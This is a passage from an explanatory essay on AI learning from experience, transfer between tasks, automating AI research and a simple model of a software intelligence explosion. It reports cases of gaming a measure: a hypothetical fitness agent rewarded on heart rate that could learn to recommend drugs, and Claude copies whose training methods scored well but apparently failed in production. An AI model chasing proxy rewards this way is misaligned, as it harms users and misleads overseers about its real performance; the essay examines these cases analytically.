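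Silver and Sutton make the case for learning from the world in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Today's language models mostly answer short requests and then start afresh. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as text, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. They expect this experience to outgrow human data, as it did for AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more.

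They also explain how a user could direct such an agent without judging each action. Someone who wants to get fitter could have the agent rewarded for changes in heart rate, sleep and steps, and the system would adjust the mix of measurements if the user became dissatisfied. An agent trained this way could find good advice that no trainer would have approved. It could also learn to give bad advice, because certain drugs lower resting heart rate without making a person fitter.

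Silver, Sutton and Reed agree that new abilities will come from interacting with the world, but Reed expects the process to be much slower. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs do not settle the disagreement about speed, because a computer can check a proof as soon as it is written, while a fitness plan takes weeks to show results.

### Transfer and learning on the job

If practice in one subject improved others, a model would need less experience of each. There is some evidence of this from reinforcement learning, though Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen none that was convincing. In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model on a poker game with only three cards. They report that its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. The game is unrelated to school mathematics, but it rewards working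 through cases and weighing probabilities. The result would be more convincing if it also held for other model families, since this was again a Qwen model.

The studies that Yang and colleagues review give mixed evidence on whether skills learned from one kind of task transfer to others. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked solutions did. But reasoning learned from checkable problems helped much less with general questions than with other checkable problems, and some models improved at combinatorial puzzles by learning superficial rules of thumb. Transfer does happen, but nobody can yet predict how broad it will be for a given set of training tasks.

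Another reply to Reed is that a system need not know a job in advance if it can learn it quickly once it starts. Reed answers that researchers in a closed data centre could not tell which learning method was best without testing them on varied real problems. But simulated problems can teach a model to learn, as the random tables of Finzi and colleagues did. Scores have also risen sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. These tasks are still much simpler than running a company, and success at them shows only that some skill at learning carries over to unfamiliar problems of the same general form.

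A system with many copies could also gather experience faster than a person. If 10,000 copies each work for an hour and pool what they learn, they collect 10,000 hours of experience, or about five years of a full-time job. Pooling it is hard in practice, because developers have to obtain the records from customers and train on them without damaging the model's other skills. Extra copies also don't help when the result takes a long time to arrive. A trial of whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

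### AI research as a test case

Some parts of AI research have quick, exact tests, and others depend on judgement. Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model, which can be scored by timing the code. By the company's figures, the speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times within a year. Each further gain is harder to find, because the training calculation has a minimum running time on any given machine.

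In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested the less measurable parts of research by giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on someone else's version of their own project, but the agents failed at the stage where no program could check whether the work was good.

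A good score can also hide a weak result. Copies of Claude found training methods that scored well in the weak-teacher experiment, but the gains reportedly vanished in production. Success on the measured task is therefore consistent with the rejection of the two papers. On this evidence, AI systems have improved fastest at research tasks where they can test many ideas against a reliable measure, and they are less dependable at judging which results to believe.

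Newer figures suggest that people's share of the work is shrinking, but they come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the intern's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. The reply to the sceptic in the 2023 exchange required a system that could set those priorities too.

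Suppose that one did. Would each improvement make the next one come faster? In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the amount of research they do in a month. Efficiency here means how much a system can do with a given amount of computing. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

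$$2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.7, each takes about 35% longer. Progress then slows down, but it does not stop, and this model sets no maximum. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, treat values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, a range that covers both outcomes.

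The model also assumes that researchers never wait for outside data or for computers to run their experiments. If they do, more efficient software does not speed up research in proportion, and progress may slow even when r is above 1. If efficiency means performance on tasks with quick tests, doubling it may hardly improve a system's ability to decide what to study next, in which case its research output would not double.
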